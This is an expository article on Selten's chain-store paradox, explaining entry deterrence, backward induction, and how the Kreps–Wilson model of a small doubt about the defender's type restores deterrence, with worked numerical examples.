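# The chain-store paradox and reputations for fighting a series of challengers

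## One defender and many challengers: the game and its basic concepts

The chain-store paradox is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. One long-lived player, the defender, meets a series of challengers. Each challenger decides once whether to enter the defender's territory or stay out. After an entry, the defender either fights or accommodates, which means sharing the territory. Against any one challenger, fighting leaves the defender worse off than accommodating. But the later challengers are watching, and a fight may persuade some of them to stay out. The practical question is when deterring later challengers is worth the loss from fighting now.

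The German economist Reinhard Selten named the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). In his story, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town a local businessman is saving to open a rival shop, and the 20 raise enough money one at a time. The chain store can respond to each new shop with cooperative prices, which are better for both firms once the shop exists, or with aggressive prices that make the newcomer regret opening. Most people expect the chain store to fight the early challengers. Selten showed that it would never fight if all the players were perfectly rational and knew all the payoffs and when the series ends. The paradox is this conflict between intuition and theory.

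People who run firms and states have long acted on this intuition. The economist F. M. Scherer, quoted by Kreps and Wilson (1982) in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, wrote of a "demonstration effect" in which a seller who cuts prices sharply in one market may frighten rivals away from its other markets, which is part of what it gains from the cut. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, the political scientists Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) cite a 1965 US Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam and the direct stakes only 30 percent.

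### A single encounter

Kreps and Wilson, two economists at Stanford, reduced each encounter to three possible outcomes. A payoff in the table measures how much a player values an outcome, whether for money or for any other reason.

| Challenger | Defender | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Has nothing to decide | 0 | a |
| Enters | Accommodates | b | 0 |
| Enters | Fights | b − 1 | −1 |

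Here b lies between 0 and 1, so a challenger gains from entry if the defender accommodates and loses if the defender fights. The defender does best when the challenger stays out, and after entry it prefers accommodating (payoff 0) to fighting (payoff −1).

Suppose a challenger thinks the defender will fight with probability f. Its expected payoff from entering is (1 − f)b + f(b − 1) = b − f, and its payoff from staying out is 0. It should enter if f is below b and stay out if f is above b. So b, the payoff from entering unopposed, is also the probability of a fight at which entry breaks even. The more a challenger stands to gain from entering, the more likely a fight must be to deter it, and when b is close to 1 the fight must be nearly certain.

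Let v be the defender's gain when one challenger stays out, and x its loss from one fight, both measured against accommodating. Kreps and Wilson chose their unit so that x equals 1, which makes their a the ratio v/x, the number of fights whose losses one deterred challenger offsets. In their main case a is greater than 1, so the gain from deterring one challenger exceeds the loss from one fight.

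Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) gives a numerical example. A monopolist, the incumbent, earns 300 in its market. If an entrant pays 10 to come in, the two firms can split revenue of 100 equally, which leaves the incumbent with 50 and the entrant with 40. If the incumbent starts a price war instead, it earns nothing and the entrant loses its 10. For the incumbent, v is 300 − 50 = 250 and x is 50, so a is 5. The entrant gains 40 or loses 10 and breaks even when the chance of a fight is 40/(40 + 10), so b is 0.8. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) uses the same general form, b = k/(c + k), where k is a challenger's gain from accommodated entry and c is its loss from a fight.

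The size of x affects the challenger's calculation only through what it implies about whether the defender will really fight. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that carrying out a threat need not do more damage to its target than to the person who makes it. Someone can threaten to smash an old car with a new one. The threat works if the other driver believes it, but convincing the other driver is hard.

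### Threats that a defender would not carry out

A strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation that could arise. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The single encounter has two such equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In one, the challenger enters and the defender accommodates. In the other, the challenger stays out because the defender plans to fight any entry. This is also an equilibrium because the challenger would lose by entering, and the defender can't gain by changing its plan when no entry occurs.

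Most game theorists regard the stay-out equilibrium as a mistake. If the challenger enters anyway, the defender gets 0 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it will accommodate. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came, so the threat to fight is empty. Even a 1 in 100 chance that the challenger enters by mistake would make the defender drop a plan to fight, because that plan lowers its expected payoff by 1/100 compared with a plan to accommodate.

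Theorists rule out empty threats by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which is stricter than requiring a Nash equilibrium. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, when everyone knows exactly how play got there. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The single encounter has one proper subgame, the defender's choice after an entry. Fighting is not a best choice there, so only entry followed by accommodation is subgame perfect.

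Backward induction is the usual way to find such an equilibrium. It solves the last move first, then the move before it given that solution, and so on back to the start. In the single encounter this takes two steps. If the challenger enters, the defender accommodates. The challenger foresees this and enters because b is greater than 0.

The same weakness appears when there are many challengers. Suppose the defender's strategy is "always fight" and every challenger's strategy is "never enter". No challenger can gain by entering alone, since it would be fought and receive b − 1, which is negative. The defender receives a in every encounter, the most the game offers. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it looks like successful deterrence. But it is still not subgame perfect, as both Kreps and Wilson and Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, note. If the last challenger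 entered, the defender would lose x by fighting and have no later challengers to deter, so everyone can see that it would not fight. The threat to fight the last challenger is therefore empty, and Selten's paradox concerns how this affects the earlier encounters.

### What the future is worth

A fight costs x now and brings its return later, so the exchange depends on how much the defender cares about later encounters. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. The encounter after that gets δ², and so on. Suppose, as generously as possible, that one fight would deter every future challenger in an endless series. The return would be

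δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

A normal defender, one who loses from each fight taken alone, should never fight if x is greater than this sum, so Dilmé and Kolb set such cases aside at the outset. Equivalently, fighting can be worthwhile only if δ exceeds x/(x + v), or 1/(a + 1), which is the cutoff Kreps and Wilson give. For Rasmusen's incumbent the cutoff is 50/300, or one sixth, and only an extremely impatient firm would fall below it.

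The discount factor can also account for uncertainty about whether more challengers will come. If interest is 5 percent per period and there is a 10 percent chance each time that the series stops, then δ is 0.9/1.05, about 0.86, and the sum above comes to 6v. Rasmusen points out that a constant chance of stopping works like discounting in an endless game, because the outlook is the same however long the series has lasted. If the series must end by some fixed date, even at an unknown time, the time left shrinks towards zero and backward induction can again start from a last move.

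These figures give an upper limit on the value of a fight, because in practice a fight only makes challengers more likely to stay out. If it raises the chance that the next challenger stays out by p and has no other effect, fighting is worthwhile when δpv is greater than x. With no discounting, Rasmusen's incumbent would need p to be above one fifth.

Some challengers have b greater than 1, so they gain by entering even if a fight is certain. The undeterrable share q is the proportion of challengers like this. A defender who fights every entry and deters everyone else earns (1 − q)v − qx per encounter on average. A larger q lowers this return because the defender deters fewer challengers and fights more often.

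### What the challengers know and believe

Backward induction requires the earlier players to know that the defender would accommodate the last challenger, to know that the others know it, and to reason accordingly. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may suppose that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

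The difference matters to a chain store. Suppose every challenger knows that the defender loses by fighting, but none is sure that the others know. An early challenger might then stay out, expecting the defender to fight to deter the rest. Kreps and Wilson credit this observation to the economist Paul Milgrom. They call common knowledge of the defender's payoffs "a very strong assumption" for any real application, and I see nothing in the history of firms or states that contradicts them.

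The standard way to model challengers' doubts, which Mailath and Samuelson (2015) survey in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, is to suppose that the long-lived player (here, the defender) is one of several types and that the other players do not know which. The simplest version has a normal type and a tough type, who always fights. The tough type may have lower costs, enjoy fighting, or just follow a fixed rule. The defender's reputation is the probability that challengers, having seen the record, assign to the defender being the tough type. The prior, μ, is that probability before they have seen anything.

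Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how the record changes the reputation. Let r be the chance that a normal defender would fight a given entry. A challenger who starts from μ expects a fight with probability μ + (1 − μ)r. If a fight follows, the new reputation is

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)r).

If μ = 0.1 and normal defenders fight half the time, one fight raises the reputation from 0.10 to about 0.18. If they fight one time in ten, it rises to about 0.53, and if they never fight, a single fight proves the defender is tough. If normal defenders always fight, the reputation stays at 0.10, because a fight is then no evidence of type. Accommodation reduces the reputation to zero, because tough defenders never accommodate. The reputation doesn't change when a challenger stays out.

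A fight impresses later challengers most when they think a normal defender would not have fought, but a normal defender has most reason to fight when challengers are easy to impress. An equilibrium therefore has to specify both strategies and beliefs. Every move must be the best available given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Kreps and Wilson call their version a sequential equilibrium, and Dilmé and Kolb use a close relative, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that had zero probability, such as accommodation when everyone was certain the defender would fight. The theorist has to assume a belief in such cases, and Kreps and Wilson assume that challengers take any accommodation as proof that the defender is normal. Using this equilibrium, they showed that even a small μ can bring deterrence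 back in a long series.

### Reputation, capability, commitment and announcement

Reputation in this sense is other people's belief about what the defender will do. It differs from capability, which is the power to fight at all. A rich chain store can afford a price war in every town and still prefer to share each market. Schelling warned that money, physical strength and military power are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining, and can even count against the side that has them. Capability is still necessary. Kreps and Wilson note that earlier work on entry looked for investments, such as spare capacity, that would make fighting the incumbent's best reply after an entry. They argue that in a repeated game the investments only have to make fighting possible, and perhaps make it look more likely to be worthwhile.

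Challengers can also be unsure how capable the defender is. *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (2025) models an incumbent that wants later entrants to regard it as capable. A capable incumbent profits immediately from responding to an early entry, while a less capable one would respond only for the sake of its reputation, and so has no reason to respond unless later entrants will see it.

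If the incumbent in Rasmusen's market told the entrant that entry would mean a price war, the entrant would ignore the threat, because words change nobody's payoffs. Even an entrant unsure of the defender's type would learn nothing from it, because a normal defender would make the same threat as a tough one. When both types are certain to say the same thing, Bayes' rule leaves the reputation at μ. A fight can change beliefs because it lowers the normal type's immediate payoff.

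Commitment means having made it impossible, or too expensive, to do otherwise. Schelling described it as a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Rasmusen's incumbent could similarly commit to fighting by contracting to pay an outsider 60 whenever it accommodates. Accommodation would then bring 50 − 60 = −10 and a price war 0, so the threat to fight would be credible even in a single encounter with no doubt about the incumbent. Schelling also saw a weakness in such contracts. Once a firm has entered, the outsider collects nothing if the incumbent fights, so it should be willing to release the incumbent from the contract for a small sum.

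A defender with only a reputation is still free to accommodate the next challenger, but doing so would destroy a valuable belief among challengers that it might be tough. The literature often calls the tough type a "commitment type", which blurs this point, because the normal type who imitates it has committed to nothing. Reputation can still partly substitute for commitment. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it will face later claims and others would see it back down. If the threat or its outcome stays secret, the company has no reputation at stake, and its threat is no more convincing than the motorist's.

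## Selten's paradox: why a rational chain store should never fight

Selten published his 1974 working paper as a journal article in 1978. He used the chain store story as a convenient way to describe a game and warned readers not to mistake it for a model of a real market. The 20 challengers, one in each town, decide in a fixed order, and each knows everything that happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs are the same in every town, and the store maximizes its total over all 20 without discounting.

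| Challenger | Store | Challenger's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Has nothing to decide | 1 | 5 |
| Enters | Accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Fights | 0 | 0 |

Compared with accommodating, the store gains v = 5 − 2 = 3 when a challenger stays out and loses x = 2 when it fights, so one challenger staying out offsets the loss from 1.5 fights. A challenger that enters gains 1 if the store accommodates and loses 1 if the store fights, so b is ½.

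### The induction and the deterrence plan

Backward induction starts in town 20. If the last challenger enters, the store gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, and it has no later challengers to deter, so it accommodates. The challenger can work this out, and enters to get 2 instead of 1. Milgrom and Roberts (1981) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that this holds whatever happened in the first 19 towns.

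In town 19, a fight would cost the store 2, which would be worthwhile only if it kept the last challenger out and so earned the store an extra 3. But the last challenger enters in any case, so the store accommodates in town 19 too, and the challenger there enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18, and so on back to town 1. All 20 challengers enter, the store never fights, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

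Selten compared this with what he called deterrence theory. The store accepts the induction for the last few towns, say three, and fights any entry before that. If the first 17 challengers believe this and stay out, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them test it and the store fights all ten, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, still more than the 40 it would earn by following the induction in every town. An eleventh test would leave it worse off, with 36.

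The deterrence plan has its own last fight, in town 17. If everyone knows that the store will accommodate from town 18 onwards, fighting in town 17 deters nobody, so the store has no reason to do it. The induction then starts again from town 17 instead of town 20, and the same argument applies wherever the store plans to stop fighting.

### Why this is a paradox

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 70*, counts backward induction among what the philosopher W. V. Quine called veridical paradoxes, which are strange but true. Another example is that two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday. Few people expect this, but those who follow the proof come to believe it and would bet on it. Zeilberger grants that backward induction still challenges the foundations of game theory.

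*A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes Selten as writing that he would follow deterrence theory himself if he had to play the store. In his experience, mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". Their refusal was reasonable, because a store that ignored the induction would probably earn more. The paradox is a conflict between an authoritative theory and the judgement of people who understand it. Kaneko and Ishikawa note that it is not a logical paradox like the one Bertrand Russell found in set theory, because the induction doesn't contradict itself.

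Selten thought that the game also clarified an older puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When two people play it a known number of times, a similar induction rules out cooperation. Cooperation could still arise if the players come to care about each other's goodwill as they play. Selten found this kind of explanation less satisfactory for the chain store. A store that fights its challengers has no partner whose goodwill it could come to value.

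If the induction's steps are valid but its conclusion is still unacceptable, at least one of its four premises must be wrong. It assumes that everyone knows which encounter is the last, that the payoffs are common knowledge, that nothing links one town to the next except what later challengers have observed, and that everyone continues to expect rational play whatever has happened so far.

### A known last encounter

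Few real firms could name their last challenger. Suppose that the series never ends, and that the store's discount factor is δ. Milgrom and Roberts describe an equilibrium of this endless game in which the threat to fight is credible. The store fights every entry as long as it has never accommodated one. Challengers stay out as long as it has never accommodated, and all of them enter once it has. If someone enters anyway, the store can fight, for 0 now and 5 in every later town, or accommodate, for 2 now and 2 in every later town. Fighting is at least as good when

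5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/(1 − δ),

that is, when δ is 0.4 or more. The store would then carry out its threat at any point in the game, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

The endless game has another subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every challenger enters and the store never fights, and Milgrom and Roberts show that there can be uncountably many more. Suppose the store fights entry in every town on some list and accommodates it everywhere else. Challengers in listed towns stay out and the others enter. If the store ever accommodates in a listed town, or fights in an unlisted one, every later challenger enters and the store accommodates them all. With Selten's payoffs and δ = 0.9, this is an equilibrium for any endless list in which consecutive towns are at most eight apart. For example, the store could protect every fifth town, or every town from the hundredth onwards.

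Milgrom and Roberts concluded that the endless game has no predictive power. They added that no fight ever happens in these equilibria, so the game can't explain the price wars economists believe they have observed.

Dropping the last encounter also creates an odd jump in the theory's predictions. The store never fights in a series of 20 towns, or 20 million, but it may deter everyone in an endless series. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, thought that a firm would behave in much the same way early in a long series whether or not the series had an end. That seems right, so the paradox remains for any long series with a known end.

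### Payoffs that are common knowledge

Milgrom and Roberts give an example with only two challengers, one early and one late, in which the induction fails as soon as common knowledge fails. Three situations are equally likely. In one, the store is a predator that fights automatically. In the other two, which can be called open and hidden, it is an ordinary store that gets 1 if a challenger stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −0.2 if it fights. A challenger gets 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the store accommodates, and 0 if it enters and the store fights.

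There are three possible situations: the store is a predator, or it is an ordinary store in either the open or the hidden situation. The early challenger knows which of the three holds. The store knows whether it is a predator, but an ordinary store can't tell whether its situation is open or hidden. The late challenger recognises the open situation but can't tell the hidden one from the one in which the store is a predator.

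When the late challenger can't tell whether the store is ordinary, entry gives it an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.5, so it stays out for 0.8 unless it has seen the store accommodate. If an ordinary store accommodates the early challenger, it reveals its type, the late challenger enters too, and the store gets 0 in total. If it fights, it loses 0.2 but has an even chance of gaining 1 from the late challenger, for an expected total of 0.3. The store therefore fights, and the early challenger, foreseeing this, stays out.

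In the open situation, every player knows that the store loses by fighting. The early challenger still stays out, because the store doesn't know whether the late challenger knows this. The example's numbers favour deterrence, since one store in three is a predator and a one in five chance of a fight is enough to keep a challenger out. In a long series, far less doubt is enough to deter challengers.

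### Separate towns

In Selten's game, a fight in town 7 doesn't use up money the store needs in town 8 or hurt the challenger there. Real markets are rarely so separate. A price war might drain the store's cash, or frighten a bank that lends to several of the challengers. Milgrom and Roberts mention a store playing a larger game in which fighting these challengers serves another purpose. Links like these could make a fight worthwhile for its direct effects, even without a reputation to gain. Assuming that the towns are separate is unrealistic but fairly harmless, since it isolates what a reputation can do by itself.

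### Rationality expected after contrary evidence

Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, considered a case in which the first seven challengers trusted the induction and entered, and the store fought all seven. According to the theory, this could not happen. Trockel asked what the challenger in town 8 should then think, and whether it should still enter.

The induction requires a challenger that has seen the store fight seven times to treat those fights as separate slips with no bearing on the eighth encounter, though hardly anyone would reason this way about a real store. As Milgrom and Roberts put it, repeated observations of behaviour that the entrant never expected to see "cannot and do not shake its absolute confidence" about what comes next.

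Bayes' rule can't determine the new reputation here, because μ and r are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Li, Koons and Zhang (2009) argue in *From the Logical Point of View* that a general solution to the paradox can't assume players' beliefs are ordinary probabilities between 0 and 1.

Trockel noticed that the eighth challenger could stay out without doubting that the store was rational. If the challengers in towns 8 to 16 all stay out, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those towns alone, more than the 40 it would have earned by never fighting. A store that foresaw this had good reason to fight. But the reasoning is circular, because the seven fights were worthwhile only if they persuaded the eighth challenger to stay out.

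Philosophers and game theorists have mostly argued this point over the centipede game, which comes from Rosenthal's paper. Two players take turns to end the game or continue it. The payoffs grow as the game goes on, but each player would rather end it now than have the other end it on the next turn. Backward induction implies that the first player ends the game immediately. John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz ask in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) what the second player should think if the first one continues. The second player might doubt that the first is rational, or that the first believes the second is rational, and either doubt would stop the induction. Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, considers it generally accepted that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has departed from it.

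Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, defended the induction. He proved that the first player ends the centipede game immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at every point they actually reach. This result doesn't carry over to the chain store. Suppose there is a single town, and the challenger stays out because it expects a fight. The store never has to choose, so nobody has acted irrationally at any point that play reached. To rule this out, the challenger must also expect rational choices at points that play never reaches. Aumann's earlier general theorem on common knowledge of rationality covers the chain store, but it needs this stronger assumption.

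Rabinowicz (2000) reports in *Backward induction in games* that critics of backward induction have called such assumptions implausible or even incoherent. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* proposes a weaker assumption, under which the players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they don't believe that they will be irrational. That may be enough for a plan made at the start, but seven fights would give the players good reason to stop presuming later rationality.

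### Probabilities for every move

Rosenthal proposed that players should never be certain about one another's moves. He asked people to imagine choosing between taking a sum of money and passing the move to an anonymous stranger described as very sensible. The stranger could then choose either nothing for both of them, or a million dollars for the first player and one dollar for himself. A rational stranger would take the dollar. Yet everyone Rosenthal asked was willing to accept some guaranteed sum below a million instead of passing.

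He concluded that players should assign a subjective probability to every later move in a game and then apply backward induction using those probabilities. Other players might make mistakes, decide that a full analysis isn't worth the effort, have doubts about the payoffs, or have a different idea of what is rational.

In the centipede game, small doubts grow as the induction moves backwards. Rosenthal supposed that a player picks the better of two options with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, capped at 1, where D is the difference in payoff. In his example, D is 1 at the last move, so the player there ends the game with probability 0.9. One move earlier, the other player compares 8 from ending the game with an expected 7.3 from continuing, and ends it with probability 0.78. By the time the induction reaches the first move, both players are sure to continue.

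Rosenthal claimed that the chain-store game works in a similar way but didn't give the details, and the argument has a gap. The store's immediate loss from fighting is 2 in every town. If the probability of a fight depends only on payoff differences, a fight in town 19 doesn't change what the last challenger expects, so it gains the store nothing. Challengers' doubts grow only if they take one fight as a sign that another is more likely. Milgrom and Roberts report that the economist Macgregor confirmed Rosenthal's conjecture in 1979, and they illustrate it with a store that believes entrants will expect it to repeat its past behaviour.

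Once challengers extrapolate like this, an early fight can be worthwhile even if it has very little effect. Suppose that fighting in town 1 raised each later challenger's chance of staying out by 4 percentage points and changed nothing else. The expected gain would be 19 × 0.04 × 3 = 2.28, which is more than the 2 lost by fighting. In town 19, a fight would have to raise the last challenger's chance of staying out by more than 66 points. Rosenthal admitted that he had no general method for finding these probabilities, which is a serious gap because the decision to fight depends so heavily on them.

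### Trockel's reordering of the moves

Trockel changed the order of moves to allow reputation while keeping perfect rationality and common knowledge of the payoffs. In each town the store first fixes its response to an entry, and the challenger then chooses whether to enter without seeing that decision. Trockel argued that this is the same decision problem as Selten's, because the store's decision matters only if the challenger enters.

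Trockel's version has a sequential equilibrium that Selten's lacks, in which the store writes "fight" and the challenger stays out. A store that is certain the challenger will stay out loses nothing by writing "fight", and a challenger that is certain the envelope contains "fight" does best to stay out. Because more than one equilibrium is possible in each town, a record of fights can help challengers judge which one the store is playing.

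The two games are probably not equivalent. If the store could open the envelope after an entry, it would change its instructions to "accommodate", and the game would be Selten's again. Even if the envelope stays sealed, any chance of an entry makes "accommodate" the better instruction, and seven entries in a row suggest that the chance is more than slight. Trockel acknowledged that entry followed by accommodation is still the only equilibrium robust to small mistakes.

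Trockel's version has the same weakness as the endless series: deterrence is one equilibrium among many, and nothing in the game selects it. He considered this an advantage, because people differ in how much an event impresses them and several outcomes may be rational.

### Selten's three levels of decision

Selten accepted the induction but gave up the assumption that people decide by reasoning alone. He proposed that they can reach a decision on three levels. On the level of routine, they do what worked in past situations that look similar, often by crude standards. On the level of imagination, they picture how events might unfold after each option. On the level of reasoning, the only one game theory allows for, they analyse a simplified model of the situation, using assumptions that come from imagination.

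People choose by routine which levels to use and, if the levels produce different decisions, which decision to follow. The manager of a chain store might imagine a few price wars scaring off later challengers. The manager could find no mistake in the induction and still act on what they imagined. This accounts for the reaction Selten had seen in his colleagues. It also fits the plan to stop fighting near the end, when it is hard to imagine a fight scaring anyone off. In *Some Remarks on Bounded Rationality*, Selten later stressed that the limits of rationality are motivational as well as cognitive.

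The three-level theory explains a decision afterwards much better than it predicts one. It gives no rule for when imagination will override reasoning, so it can't predict in which town the store will stop fighting. Kaneko and Ishikawa, who consider the paradox still open, try to be more exact about the centipede game. Their players have a limited ability to compare payoffs and, once the game is under way, continue out of inertia unless they notice a clear reason to stop. Players who can compare payoffs finely end the game at the first move, as the induction predicts. If at least one player's ability is low, the game goes on almost to the end. Kaneko and Ishikawa argue that this fits the attitude Selten described.

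Trockel objected that the paradox was no reason to abandon perfect rationality. Milgrom and Roberts had a stronger version of this objection because they could explain deterrence without his change to the order of moves. In their model, the store and all its challengers can be perfectly rational, and the store may still gain by fighting early on if the challengers aren't quite certain that it is rational.

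## The Kreps and Wilson solution: a small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson published their solution in 1982, in the same journal issue as Milgrom and Roberts, and their model is the easier of the two to work through. As in Selten's game, the series has a known end, every challenger sees the whole record, and everyone is perfectly rational. The only change is that the challengers assign a probability μ, which may be very small, to the defender being tough.

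A tough defender gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accommodating, so it would fight even in a single encounter. A normal defender has the payoffs described earlier for the single encounter, with a > 1.

We number the challengers backwards, so that each challenger's number is the number of encounters left, counting its own. In a series of 20, challenger 20 comes first and challenger 1 comes last. The defender's reputation when a challenger arrives is p, which equals μ at the start of the series.

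### Solving the game from the end

A normal defender accommodates challenger 1, just as in Selten's game, because it has nobody left to deter. Only a tough defender would fight, and the defender is tough with probability p. Entry breaks even when the chance of a fight is b, so challenger 1 enters if p is below b and stays out if it is above. This is the first departure from Selten's induction, in which the last challenger entered whatever had happened before. A normal defender now gets a payoff of a from the last encounter if its reputation is high enough and 0 if it isn't, so it may gain by fighting challenger 2.

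Suppose that challenger 2 enters when p is above b, and that everyone expects a normal defender to fight. Challenger 1 then learns nothing about the defender's type from a fight, so p stays above b and challenger 1 stays out. The defender loses 1 by fighting and gains a when challenger 1 stays out. If it accommodated instead, it would reveal that it was normal, and challenger 1 would enter. A normal defender therefore fights, as expected.

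When p is below b, a normal defender must, in equilibrium, fight with some probability r strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone expected it to fight for certain, a fight would leave its reputation at p, so challenger 1 would enter anyway and the defender would lose 1 without deterring it. If everyone expected it to accommodate for certain, a fight would convince challenger 1 that the defender was tough. Challenger 1 would then stay out, and a normal defender would gain a − 1 by fighting.

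A normal defender will randomize only if fighting and accommodating are equally good. For that, challenger 1 must sometimes enter and sometimes stay out after a fight, which it will do only if it is indifferent. The fight must therefore raise the reputation to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is p divided by the total chance of a fight from either type, so

p + (1 − p)r = p/b.

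Dilmé and Kolb use a general form of this relation as a shortcut. The total chance of a fight is the defender's current reputation divided by the reputation at which a normal defender would fight for certain. Here that chance is p/b, so challenger 2 enters if p/b is less than b, which means that p is less than b².

The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger. With n encounters left, a normal defender fights for certain if its reputation is above bⁿ⁻¹, because that is enough to keep the next challenger out. If its reputation is lower, it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the reputation to bⁿ⁻¹. This requires

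r = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / (bⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)).

The total chance of a fight is then p/bⁿ⁻¹. Challenger n enters if this is less than b, and so it stays out if

p > bⁿ.

When the defender's reputation is exactly at its threshold, a challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out, and in equilibrium it stays out with probability 1/a. The defender gains a if the challenger stays out, so its average gain is 1, which exactly offsets the defender's loss from the fight that raised its reputation to the threshold.

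A single accommodation proves that the defender is normal. Its reputation falls to 0, and Selten's induction applies to the rest of the series. Every later challenger enters, and the defender accommodates them all. If it fought one of them, the others would still enter.

Because b is less than 1, the threshold bⁿ rises as n falls, so a reputation that is more than sufficient early on becomes too small near the end. As long as a is greater than 1, its size doesn't affect the thresholds, so a defender with much to gain from deterrence is certain to keep out exactly as many challengers as one with little to gain. If a is less than 1, the gain from deterring one challenger is smaller than the loss from one fight, and Kreps and Wilson found that play near the end becomes more complicated. Early challengers still stay out if the series is long enough.

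### An example with 20 challengers

Let b = 1/2, μ = 1/10 and a = 2. Counting back from the last challenger, the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The table shows how the game proceeds.

| Challenger | Threshold | Reputation on arrival | Chance of a fight after entry | Challenger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 1/32 or less | 1/10 | 1 | Stays out |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | 4/5 | Stays out |
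| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 2/5 | Enters |
| 2, if the defender fought 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Even chance of entering |
| 1, if the defender fought 3 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Even chance of entering |
| 1, if the defender fought 3 and 2 stayed out | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Enters |
| Any, after an accommodation | As above | 0 | 0 | Enters |

A reputation of 1/10 is between 1/16 and 1/8, so challengers 20 to 4 stay out and challenger 3 enters. Challenger 4 stays out because it would face an 80 percent chance of a fight, and 50 percent is enough to deter it, even though a normal defender would accommodate it two times in nine.

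Challenger 3 faces a 40 percent chance of a fight. Tough defenders account for 10 percentage points of this, and normal defenders account for the other 30. Since the defender is normal with probability 90 percent, a normal defender fights with probability 1/3. If the defender fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. If it accommodates, challengers 2 and 1 both enter.

After a fight with challenger 3, challenger 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it enters, a normal defender again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises the defender's reputation to 1/2, which makes challenger 1 indifferent too. If challenger 2 stays out, nobody learns anything more about the defender, so its reputation stays at 1/4, which is too low to deter challenger 1.

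A normal defender expects 17 × 2 = 34 from the first 17 encounters and 0 from the last three, where any fight loses it 1 and has an even chance of gaining it 2. It would get 0 from the whole series if challengers were sure it was normal, and 40 if an unbreakable commitment to fight kept them all out. The challengers' belief that there is a 10 percent chance it is tough is therefore worth 85 percent as much to it as that commitment.

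In Selten's own game b is also 1/2, and a is 1.5. With the same 10 percent doubt, the challengers in the first 17 towns stay out, and the store expects 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Selten's deterrence theory gives the same total, but backward induction rules out that plan, starting with its last fight. With the doubt, as long as the store has never accommodated, there is no town from which onward everyone is sure it will accommodate, so the induction cannot start.

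Nobody enters in the first 17 encounters, so the defender never fights. Its reputation stays at 1/10, and the defender loses nothing by maintaining it. Over the whole series, a normal defender fights only about 0.4 times on average (1/3 against challenger 3 and 1/18 against challenger 2).

In this model, challengers stay out because they can work out in advance that the defender would fight, so the defender doesn't have to fight anyone first. In the story that made the paradox intuitive, a store fights its first few challengers at a loss to frighten the rest. The model explains why a rational challenger might stay out, but not why price wars would break out early in a series. Explaining those requires some challengers who are willing to enter even when they expect a fight, as in the Milgrom and Roberts model.

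Kreps and Wilson also considered a version of the game in which the defender and the challenger choose at the same moment, and the aggressive choice leaves a normal defender worse off in that encounter whatever the challenger does. A firm would be in this position if it had to decide whether to set low prices before knowing whether a rival would enter. With a small μ, a normal defender still makes the aggressive choice in every early encounter of a long series, and the challengers still stay out. The defender therefore gives up some immediate payoff in each of these encounters to keep its reputation.

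### Why any positive doubt is enough in a long series

Surprisingly, a very small doubt about the defender is enough to keep challengers out. Tough defenders can be extremely rare and still matter, because normal defenders imitate them. A challenger doesn't care whether the defender is tough or only pretending, as long as it would fight either way. The result would be no surprise if the defender were probably tough. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, makes this point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where assuming that many players follow an unusual rule would assume the problem away.

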